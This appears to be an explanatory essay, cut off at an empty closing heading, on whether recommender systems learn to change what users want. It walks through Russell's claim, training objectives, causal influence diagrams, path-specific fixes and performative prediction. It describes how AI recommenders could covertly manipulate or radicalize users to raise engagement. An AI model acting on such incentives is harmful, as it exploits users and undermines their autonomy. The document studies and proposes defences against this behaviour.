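# Do deployed recommender systems act on incentives to change what users want?

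## The claim, and what would make it true

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as social media posts, videos, songs, news stories, products or advertisements. Unlike a search engine, it often works without a query from the user. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), research on social media recommendation has produced mixed evidence about its effects on adolescent well-being, polarization and news consumption. Most of the public debate is about effects like these. A narrower argument, well known in AI safety, is that such effects might arise because the algorithms learn to change people in ways that raise the score the algorithms maximize.

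Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known form in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Social media algorithms, Russell writes, typically aim to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. Russell says the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people things they already like to click on, since a service can show predictable users items they are likely to click. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, makes the claim just as strongly, describing recommenders that gradually modify people's preferences and personalities and adding that these "are very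 simple algorithms".

This claim is true only if three conditions hold. First, recommendations must be able to change what people want. Second, the change must make people more valuable to the service. Making them more predictable is not enough, because someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but gives the service no clicks. Third, this benefit must affect the algorithm's training, even though it arrives long after the recommendation that caused it.

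The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that any system at the time did. Freitas-Groff reasoned that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be lost in noise and small compared with the gain from showing people what they are already likely to click on. The post also distinguishes Russell's effect from a weaker one that is easy to confuse with it. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may become more likely to click on its later videos because they have gained information. Russell seems to claim that algorithms change what people want even when their information stays the same.

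In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at less than 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok, because people are "just not that predictable". Behavior this noisy would make the effect of one recommendation on clicks some weeks later very hard to detect. But such low rates also leave plenty of room for improvement, and Narayanan adds that the algorithms are accurate in the aggregate even though they are imprecise about individuals. Settling Freitas-Groff's objection therefore requires measuring the relative size of the two gains.

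### How a large recommender works

A large recommender is a chain of programs, only some of which learn, though Russell writes of "the algorithm" in the singular. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed the usual chain from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

Automated moderation first removes items in undesirable categories. Candidate generation then cuts what is left, potentially millions of items, to 500 or so that might interest the user, often with a smaller and cheaper version of the model that does the final ranking. On YouTube this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. For each surviving candidate, machine-learning models estimate the probability that this particular user will like it, comment on it, share it and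 so on. Engineers train these models on records of past engagement, and the objective in training is predictive accuracy. A formula then combines the estimates into one score:

score = w₁ · Pr(like) + w₂ · Pr(comment) + w₃ · Pr(share) + … + other terms

The weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) express how much the platform values each kind of response. A weight can be negative, such as the one on the probability that the user will ask to see fewer posts like this one. The other terms include penalties for items that look like low-quality news or advertising farms. The system then sorts the items by score, re-ranks them to break up runs of similar items, and shows the user the top of the list.

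The social network X published code in 2026 that follows this plan. Its "For You" feed draws on accounts the user follows and on posts from elsewhere, and X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that the predictions are based on each user's history of likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes. According to a walkthrough of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the model predicts about sixty responses per post, and a like has a weight of 0.5 and an ordinary reply a weight of 5. Suppose the model gives one post a 4% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply. Together these add 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.002 = 0.03 to its score. A post with a 1% chance of each gets 0.055 and ranks higher, other things being equal, although the user is less likely to like or reply to it.

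That sum includes no term for what the user will want next month. According to Narayanan, this is because companies care about revenue and about users coming back but have no good way to measure how a single choice about a feed affects either in the long term, whereas they get engagement data on every post. Longer-term goals enter in other ways. Thorburn and colleagues report that some companies, including Google and LinkedIn, have used an algorithm to choose the weights to raise a single overriding metric, such as retention. Re-ranking can also serve longer-term goals. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) points out that a feed with less variety may be more engaging today but worsen the user's experience over time. So an incentive to change users could exist in one part of the system but not in the part that predicts clicks.

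### Three kinds of learner

The kind of learner determines how far into the future its training takes outcomes into account. A *click predictor* is a model that estimates a user's immediate response to an item, which can be a click, a like or the minutes watched. Engineers train it by supervised learning, meaning on past cases with known outcomes, and the system then shows the items that score highest.

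A *contextual bandit* learns from its own choices. It picks an item based on the user's current features, sees the immediate reward and adjusts. Occasionally it tries an item of uncertain appeal to find out how people respond. It treats each choice as unrelated to later ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, observe that bandit algorithms typically assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, though some drop this assumption.

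*Long-horizon reinforcement learning* credits a recommendation with later rewards, so its effects on the user's future behaviour count. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. At γ = 0.9, a click ten steps away has about a third of the weight of a click now (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At γ = 0, it has no weight, and the learner is *myopic*. Click predictors and contextual bandits are also myopic, because they are trained only on the immediate reward or prediction error.

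Suppose 8% of users would click on a celebrity clip and 5% would click on the first episode of a ten-part series. A good click predictor ranks the clip first. A bandit may occasionally try the episode but will settle on the clip. A long-horizon learner could learn to rank the episode first, because people who start the series return for the rest. Even then, the series may not have changed anyone's tastes, since the viewers may always have liked such programmes and just not known about this one.

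### What counts as a change in the user

Russell's claim is about preferences, but platforms record behaviour. A person who watches more cycling videos than a year ago may want cycling more. The record would look the same if they had discovered a good channel, come to believe that cycling is safe, or fallen into the habit of opening the app at a fixed hour and watching whatever comes first. A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants or likes, rather than in what they know, are offered or happen to click.

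Click records alone cannot distinguish these cases. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities* (2022) explains that behaviour results from both people's preferences and their ineffective attempts to satisfy them, so preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. What people click on can differ widely from what they want. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of X's feed in which the better the algorithm read users' behaviour, the further its choices drifted from what they cared about.

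Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change in a learner's data caused by its own outputs, and they distinguish two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of users changes. Inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, so the average reader becomes more extreme although no individual has changed. In concept shift, the same users respond differently to the same items. Their example is that exposure to a fake news story makes it seem more accurate, and so presumably raises interest in such stories. That is first a change in belief, and it remains open whether the reader's preferences change too. The supply of items can also change. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking what spreads, which gradually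 changes what everyone else has to choose from.

### What "manipulate" adds to "influence"

Any recommender that people use influences them. Saying that it manipulates them is a stronger claim. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four things that manipulation may involve beyond influence: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward, or lowers its loss, during training. The incentive is a property of the training set-up and doesn't imply that the software wants or is aware of anything. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may have an incentive and never act on it. Their notion of *intent* is stronger, and requires that the system can be understood as engaging in "a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. They make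 no claim about the system's mind or moral status. They use the notion to distinguish a harmful recommendation that came up by chance from a systematic pattern, and concede that there is no agreed way to measure intent.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is attempting to change them. If someone notices the attempt, it is persuasion when they assent and coercion when they don't. Some authors treat covertness as central to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. Recommenders easily meet a covertness requirement, since hardly any user understands how a feed works. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but cautions that relying on it sometimes backfires.

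*Harm* is even harder to define, because it requires comparing how a person fared with how they would have fared otherwise, and people change without recommenders too. But if the claim leaves out harm, it also covers useful systems. A program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster has an incentive to change their beliefs, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

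Manipulation and preference shift can each occur without the other. A music service that teaches a listener about jazz at their request may greatly change the listener's tastes without manipulating them. A sensational headline may win a click by exploiting a weakness the reader already has, without changing the reader's tastes. Carroll and colleagues find it plausible that incentives to win the immediate click partly explain the spread of clickbait and angry content, and they note that companies have had to deliberately demote such content. They regard this as some evidence that real systems have learned manipulative behaviour, though they allow that social networks and supply and demand probably explain part of the spread. It is weak evidence for Russell's claim, which is about changing people to get more clicks later.

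### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues add a category between having an incentive and acting on it. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance, such as accuracy or reward. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training experience, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

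Krueger and colleagues give the example of a recommender that could raise its accuracy by driving some users away. This incentive exists if some types of user are easier to predict than others. It stays hidden from a myopic algorithm that gets no information about how its choices alter the mix of users. It may still be revealed to an *outer loop*, a process that selects among whole learners or settings by their results, as automated tuning does. A system may also fail to act on a revealed incentive because the effect is too difficult to learn or because other incentives outweigh it. This makes evidence hard to interpret. When a system does not act on the incentive, the incentive may be hidden from it, or the system may only lack enough data. They therefore ran their own tests in very simple artificial environments.

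In these terms, Freitas-Groff grants that the incentive could be present but doubts that current systems pursue it. The incentive may not exist at all, though. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system will probably have no incentive to change people where doing so is too difficult to be worthwhile.

Whether users change is a separate question. As Krueger and colleagues note, removing an incentive to change preferences does not create an incentive to preserve them. People may still change as a by-product of recommendations chosen for other reasons. For example, some viewers of a hypothetical video app could become chess fans.

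| Situation | Incentive present? | Revealed? | Pursued? | Do users change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans are no more valuable to the app than other viewers. A click predictor shows chess clips because they draw clicks today, and some viewers become fans. | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fans click more for months afterwards. The click predictor, trained only on the next click, shows the same clips. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
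| A long-horizon learner takes over, with too little data to link a clip today to clicks next month. Chess has gone out of fashion, so it shows few chess clips. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| With more data, the long-horizon learner shows chess clips even to people who would sooner click on something else today. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The click predictor that makes fans by accident and the long-horizon learner that makes them because fans click more could look much the same from outside. In both cases, the app shows many chess clips and the number of fans grows. One difference is that the long-horizon learner accepts fewer clicks today to get more later. Also, if chess clips stopped turning viewers into fans, the long-horizon learner would show fewer of them after further training, while the click predictor would keep showing them as long as they drew clicks.

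## Theory: what each training objective rewards

Training adjusts a recommender to improve one number, called the objective. If that number does not depend on how users change, training does not reward the system for changing them, even if the company would profit from the change. Click predictors, contextual bandits and long-horizon learners have different objectives, and only the long-horizon objective includes the user's later state.

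### The three objectives

All three can be written in the same notation. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) describes a recommender in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state s is the user and their history with the system, the action a is the item recommended, and the reward r is the user's feedback, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A transition rule describes how the recommendation affects the next state. Here s also includes anything else about the user that affects later clicks, such as tastes, beliefs and habits.

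A click predictor with internal settings θ produces an estimate p(s, a; θ) of the probability of a click. Its objective is a prediction loss over N logged cases, which training makes as small as possible. A common choice is

loss(θ) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ [ yᵢ · ln p(sᵢ, aᵢ; θ) + (1 − yᵢ) · ln(1 − p(sᵢ, aᵢ; θ)) ]

where yᵢ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. Each term contains a past user, a past item and a past response. Changing θ changes the estimates but not the records, and the user's next state does not appear at all. Some of the people in the log may have changed because of earlier recommendations, which matters once engineers retrain the model, but no choice of θ can alter what those people did.

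A contextual bandit maximizes the expected immediate reward of its policy π, the rule that picks an item for each user:

immediate reward(π) = E[ r(s, π(s)) ], averaged over the users s who arrive

Unlike the click predictor, the bandit is rewarded for something it causes, namely the user's response to the item it shows. But the formula treats the mix of arriving users as independent of the bandit's choices. If today's choices affect who arrives tomorrow, or what they want, no term in the formula counts that effect.

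A long-horizon learner maximizes the discounted return:

return(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ · r(s₁, a₁) + γ² · r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The opening term is the bandit's immediate reward. In every later term, the state depends on earlier recommendations: a₀ helps to determine s₁, which helps to determine s₂, and so on. The value of a single recommendation therefore splits into two parts:

value(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′) ]

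s′ is the user's state after the recommendation, and V(s′) is the expected discounted reward from then on. The objective rewards changing the user only through V(s′), so setting γ to 0 removes that reward. V(s′) does not depend on why the user clicks more, so giving the user new information counts as much as changing their tastes if it leads to as many clicks.

A training objective can reward changing what users want even if it has no explicit term for doing so, which makes the incentive harder to see. Krueger and colleagues treat the incentive to shift the data as absent under the usual supervised learning assumption that each example is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but as present once predictions influence later examples.

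### Predictable users and users who click

Russell's claim combines a reward for accuracy with a reward for clicks, but the two can conflict. Suppose a predictor outputs the true probability p that a user clicks an item. Its expected log loss on that item is −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

| User's click probability | Expected prediction loss (lower is better) | Expected clicks per 100 items |
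|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 90 |

When a user's chance of clicking is below 50%, raising it increases the reward for clicks but reduces the reward for accuracy. A user who moves from 5% to 20% clicks four times as often but is harder to predict. Narayanan's estimates of how often people engage with recommended posts are well below 50%. In this range, a system that was rewarded for accuracy and could change its users would do best by making them click even less.

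The claim makes more sense if "predictable" means that a person's interests are concentrated. Suppose one user clicks on 10% of the items they see from each of ten topics, while another clicks on 91% of football items and 1% of items from each of the other nine topics. Averaged over topics, both click 10% of the time. But the recommender chooses the topic, so it can show the football fan only football and get 91 clicks per 100 items, compared with 10 from the other user. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, suggest a similar mechanism, in which a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, making a higher click rate easier to achieve.

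*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) mentions two reasons, besides predictability, why changing users' preferences could increase clicks. A service may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with a strong preference for one type of content may engage more than people with neutral preferences. A recommender that maximizes clicks could therefore have an incentive to change people even if the change doesn't make them more predictable.

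### When a change in the user is worth its cost

A two-item example shows how the discount factor decides the matter. A user clicks on item A with probability 0.5 every time. The same user clicks on item B with probability 0.4 when it first appears and 0.6 every time after that. The expected discounted returns are

always A: 0.5 / (1 − γ)

always B: 0.4 + 0.6 · γ / (1 − γ)

Showing B yields 0.1 fewer expected clicks than showing A at the first step and 0.1 more at every later step. The discounted gains total 0.1 · γ / (1 − γ), which exceeds the initial loss exactly when γ is greater than 0.5. At γ = 0.9, always showing B yields 5.8 discounted expected clicks and always showing A yields 5.0. A myopic system shows A because 0.5 is greater than 0.4 at the first step, so it never reaches the higher click rate.

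More generally, if changing the user loses c clicks now and gains g clicks at every later step, the change increases total discounted clicks when γ exceeds c / (c + g). This formula quantifies Freitas-Groff's objection. If B still lost 0.1 clicks at first but raised later clicks by only 0.001 per step, γ would have to exceed 0.99. Even then, the learner would have to detect a difference of one click per thousand steps.

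The effect must also last for more than one further showing. If B's higher click rate lasted for only one, the gain would be 0.1 · γ, which is less than the loss for any γ below 1. If it lasted for two, γ would have to exceed about 0.62 for the gain to outweigh the loss.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general result. They add to the usual framework a variable for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximize the sum of these evaluations, each made by the person as they are at that moment. The theorem covers simple cases in which the person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher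 long-run average reward in the second state than it ever could in the first, and the horizon is long enough, then every optimal policy moves the person to the second state.

In one example, a man called Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he came to believe them. Showing him such content scores −100 the first time and +100 each time after. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so influencing Bob gives a positive total only when the system plans at least three steps ahead.

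A longer horizon can also remove a reason to influence people. In Carroll, Foote and colleagues' model of clickbait, a sensational item earns more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. A system with a one-step horizon always picks clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. They say YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

They describe the clickbait case as an incentive for influence even at a horizon of one step. This doesn't contradict the formulas, because they define the term differently. Under their definition, an objective creates such an incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's evaluations develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing, even if the influence isn't what earns the reward. A myopic system is rewarded for the click on the sensational item but not for the disillusionment that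 follows, so this is not an incentive of the kind Russell describes.

### The same behavior with and without the incentive

Suppose one number in the two-item example is different, so that the user clicks on B with probability 0.52 at the first showing and 0.6 afterwards. The myopic system shows B because 0.52 is greater than 0.5. The long-horizon system also shows B, whatever its discount factor. Both keep showing it, the user's click rate rises to 0.6, and the two logs look the same, even though the myopic system chose B every time only for the immediate click.

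An experimenter also could not tell the two systems apart by removing the effect on the user, because both would still show B if it stayed at 0.52 forever. They behave differently only when changing the user means getting fewer clicks at first, as it did when B began at 0.4.

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a recommender can completely change a user's tastes without any planning. The model represents the user's tastes and each item as arrows of equal length. The user's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it runs from −1 to 1. Each time the user consumes an item they like, their arrow turns towards it, and the tangent of the angle shrinks by a factor of 1 + η, where η measures how impressionable the user is. With η = 0.1 and a starting affinity of 0.2, affinity reaches about 0.81 after 20 showings of the same item and 0.99 after 40. The system can therefore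 nearly maximize affinity by picking any item the user mildly likes and repeating it. This simple rule needs no representation of the future, yet it would remake the user's tastes and get nearly the highest possible reward.

The model assumes that liking always grows with exposure. Dean and Morgenstern note that people also get bored of similar content, which has the opposite effect.

Giving up clicks now for more later is better evidence of planning, but it does not show that the system is changing anyone's tastes. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) analyses recommenders whose users may leave. Suppose users leave after the first item they dislike. Everyone likes news items 80% of the time, while half of the users like comedy 99% of the time and the other half only 10%, and the system cannot tell the halves apart at first. News has the higher immediate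 reward, 0.8 against about 0.55, so a myopic system shows news and gets an average of 4 liked items per user. Always showing comedy gets about 50 because the comedy lovers stay so long, even though nobody's tastes change. The paper proves there is no limit to how far a myopic policy can fall short of the best one in this setting.

Interpreting a system's behavior therefore requires a causal model. Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that most types of incentive cannot be inferred without one.

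### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of such a model. One node stands for the system's decision, another for its utility (the quantity that training maximizes), and the rest for relevant parts of the world. Arrows run from causes to their direct effects, and an arrow into the decision node means that the system has that information available.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when a system can influence its utility by way of some variable X. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the idea by imagining two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the copy that works through X makes a difference to utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, for every optimal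 policy there must be some situation and some alternative decision d for which

E[ U, with X as it would be under d ] ≠ E[ U ]

An instrumental control incentive on X is therefore possible if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility, which can be checked from the diagram alone. A gardener deciding whether to run a sprinkler might want to control the weather, but has no instrumental control incentive on it because no arrow leads from the sprinkler to the weather.

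The example from content recommendation first appeared in the paper by Carey and colleagues. A system decides which posts to show, and its utility is the number of clicks over some period. The relevant chain is

posts to show → influenced user opinions → clicks

The user's original opinions also affect the influenced opinions, and the system uses a model of the original opinions to guide its choice. Because that choice affects the system's objective through the influenced opinions, the system may have an instrumental control incentive on them.

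This result depends on counting clicks over a period long enough for opinions to change and affect later clicks, so the diagram describes a long-horizon learner. For a click predictor or a bandit, the utility would depend only on the response to the current item, and no chain would lead to it through opinions that form afterwards.

The drawing also can't show how strong an incentive is. A chain of arrows means that some set of numbers would produce an incentive, but with the actual numbers it may be negligible, or other considerations may outweigh it. In the two-item example with B starting at 0.4, the same arrows lead from showing B to later clicks whether γ is 0.3 or 0.9, but the system shows B only when γ is 0.9.

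### Scoring clicks against the user's original opinions

Little can be done about the arrow from posts to opinions, since posts will affect what people think. Carey and colleagues propose cutting the arrow from opinions to utility instead. Their modified system earns its reward for predicted clicks, where the prediction comes from a model of what the user thought originally:

posts to show → predicted clicks ← model of original opinions

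The posts still influence the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer lead to the utility, so changing them earns nothing.

Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar constructions, gave an example in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021). A system chooses a sequence of five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they do not click. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it changes their opinion of pandas, and they click on every later panda post. Five cat posts yield about 0.97 expected clicks, and five panda posts yield 2. With the repair, the system scores every panda post at the original 0.4, for a total of about 0.66, so it shows cats. Holtman describes the effect as a kind of myopia, in which the system does less to change opinions than would maximize clicks.

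Holtman's practical objection is that it is hard to model what users thought before the system influenced them. One person's past clicks are too few for an accurate model, so engineers would have to pool data from many users, for example by sorting people into interest groups. But the pooled clicks come from people at different stages of exposure, which makes it very hard to separate original opinions from influenced ones. If many people in a group already love pandas because of earlier posts, the model may give a newcomer a high panda score too, and its estimate of the newcomer's original opinions would then include the effect of past influence on other users.

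Carey and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They suggested a prediction model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained by showing each user only one post. Holtman replied that posts are not independent in practice, and that showing each user only one post would work but would leave so little training data that recommendations might become much worse.

Armstrong and Gorman illustrate a deeper difficulty with the example of a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries a flashy, expensive sword. The new player loses, overrates the sword and buys one. Scoring purchases against the player's original ranking of the items should remove the incentive to distort that ranking. But the match also changes what the player knows about the game, and the score still depends on that knowledge. Armstrong and Gorman argue that if the player's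 knowledge and ranking are correlated, the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the ranking, which engineers meant to protect.

In reply, the researchers who developed the diagrams agreed that a system may affect a variable without having a control incentive on it, while pursuing something else. They therefore renamed the earlier paper's "control incentive" an "instrumental control incentive".

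### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes the fix by dividing the state into two parts. The system may use the robust part to earn reward, but it should not use the *delicate* part as a means to an end. A part of the state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. The paper's main example is users' preferences.

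An ordinary system maximizes U(a, Z under a), the return from taking action a when the delicate state Z responds to that action. A *path-specific objective* replaces this with

U(a, Z under ā)

where ā is a default action. The system gets credit for everything its action does except what it achieves by moving Z away from the course that Z would have taken by default. Engineers can estimate that course by simulating a trusted policy or by writing down a rule for how preferences usually develop. They can also hold preferences at their current values, which is equivalent to an earlier proposal to learn a model of the user's preferences and then freeze it.

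In the two-item example with γ = 0.9, freezing preferences keeps item B's click probability at its initial value. If B starts at 0.4, its score falls from 5.8 to 4.0, below A's 5.0, and the system shows A. If B starts at 0.52, its score is 5.2, so the system still shows B and the user still changes, even though the objective no longer rewards that change.

Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in a simulation borrowed from Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who click become more loyal to the service. An outer loop periodically replaces the worst-performing recommenders with copies of the best. When the outer loop scored the recommenders with a path-specific objective, users' preferences still drifted, but more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even completely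 random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because an accurate system shows the same topics more often.

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. But they also warn that the content that most interests a person, given their present outlook, might be the content that would radicalize them. A system could then radicalize people even without an incentive to do so.

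Using the objective on a real platform would be difficult. Beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify how much of an action's effect on the return runs through the delicate state, so engineers need a simulator or further assumptions. They must also observe something about users' beliefs and preferences, and decide which of them count as delicate. For example, item B's click rate might rise because the user has discovered a good series. Treating everything about the user as delicate would then also remove the credit for helpful introductions.

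A user's original preferences can be a poor standard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, maximizing reward by those preferences means keeping him a believer. If he later lost interest, the best policy would be to draw him back in. They call this *lock-in*, and note that relearning his preferences periodically may not help, since by then he may ask for more of the same.

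## Theory: how retraining can change users without any plan to

*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that even myopic recommenders can cause systematic, undesirable shifts in preferences. Retraining lets small shifts build up, because each new model learns from behavior that earlier models influenced.

### The retraining loop

Suppose a video service retrains its click predictor every night. During the day, the model scores videos, and the service shows the highest-scoring ones most prominently. People click partly on what they like and partly on what they see first, and some may come to like what they have watched. That night, engineers train a new model on the day's clicks, and it takes over in the morning. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the loop as two alternating steps, in which engineers optimize a model and then deploying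 it shifts the data.

Each training run fits only the records it has, but an error can grow from one run to the next. If a video gets too high a score by chance, the service shows it more prominently, more people click on it, and the next model may score it even higher. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, contrasts self-fulfilling predictions like this with self-negating ones, such as a forecast of light traffic that leads so many drivers to take a road that it jams.

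### Three effects that look alike in the records

Suppose a news app shows equal numbers of sport and politics stories, and users click on 10% of each. After several rounds of retraining, sport's share of all clicks has risen from 50% to 80%. This could have happened in at least three ways.

| What happened | Sport and politics stories per 100 shown | Click rates for sport and politics | Sport's share of clicks |
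|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 and 50 | 10% and 10% | 50% |
| Biased log: the app shows more sport | 80 and 20 | 10% and 10% | 80% |
| Changed mix: politics fans leave | 50 and 50 | 16% and 4% | 80% |
| Changed interests: the same users now prefer sport | 50 and 50 | 16% and 4% | 80% |

In the changed-mix case, half of the original users were sport fans who clicked on 16% of sport stories and 4% of politics stories, and the other half were politics fans with those rates reversed. Only the last row could involve a preference shift. Dividing clicks by the number of times the app showed each kind of story identifies the biased-log case, but distinguishing the other two requires following the same people over time. The cases are harder to tell apart on real platforms, because the recommender also decides who sees each story and how prominently.

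*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) gives an example of the biased log. Over repeated rounds of recommendation, the tastes recorded in users' profiles moved away from their starting point, and women's profiles moved towards the initial tastes of the whole population. The paper notes that the system's representation of users' preferences changed, not the preferences themselves.

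The mix of users can change because dissatisfied people leave. In a simulation in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), a user's satisfaction rises with each click and falls with each item they ignore. The user may leave when satisfaction is below a threshold, and the chance of leaving is 50% when it is half the threshold. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) models several services. Groups of users move towards services whose models make smaller errors about them, and each service retrains on the users it has, so a service could end up with only one type of user.

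A service's own records can also mislead it about people who have not joined. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds that in the worst case, existing users fulfill the model's predictions while the wider population defies them.

### Where repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the loop a mathematical form. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. In their framework, the data depend on the deployed model θ. Retraining then follows the rule

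next θ = the θ with the lowest loss on the data that the current θ produces

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces. A stable model need not be optimal.

In a simple example, a model has a single setting θ, which is also its prediction of how likely users are to click on an item. A higher prediction gets the item a better position, which makes clicks more likely, and the actual click probability is 0.3 + 0.5θ. Engineers measure squared error, (y − θ)², where y is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. On any set of records, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the click rate in those records, so each retrained model predicts the click rate that the previous model produced.

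| Deployed prediction θ | Resulting click rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.255 |
| 0.525 | 0.5625 | 0.2475 |
| 0.6 (stable point) | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 1 (optimal point) | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1θ. A learner that accounted for its own influence would therefore predict 1, raising the click rate to 0.8 and getting a loss of 0.20. Repeated retraining approaches 0.6 and stops there, because predicting 1 would have a higher loss, 0.40, on the records collected at that point. Retraining thus doubles the click rate from 0.3 to 0.6 but does not go on to exploit the users. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive to predict 1 is present but hidden from this process, though an outer loop such as population-based training might reveal it by comparing models on the data each one produces.

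Retraining can raise clicks even when this makes predictions worse. If a model predicts a click probability of θ and the actual probability is 0.1 + 0.5θ, retraining from θ = 0 moves the click rate from 0.1 towards 0.2, and the loss rises from 0.10 towards 0.16. Engagement rates on real platforms are usually this low, so a rise in clicks after retraining is not evidence that the training objective rewarded it.

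Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. The loss must curve upward at a rate of at least c. Its slope must change by at most b per unit of change in the model or the data. The data must shift by at most ε per unit of change in the model, with ε · b / c below 1. In the example, b and c are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so each round halves the distance to 0.6. If any condition fails, retraining may never settle. For instance, if everyone clicks when the prediction is below one half and nobody clicks otherwise, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the framework in terms of a model's predictions instead of its internal settings, so that it also covers neural networks.

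Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at a stable point never contradict the model. They also note that the basic framework has no memory, so the same model always produces the same data. If engineers went back to θ = 0 in the example, the click rate would return to 0.3 at once. The doubling could therefore come entirely from the item's better place on the page. To represent a lasting change in taste, the framework needs memory, as in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), where behavior depends on every model deployed so far. Its example is a music service whose past playlists still affect what people listen to.

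### When the model's influence is strong

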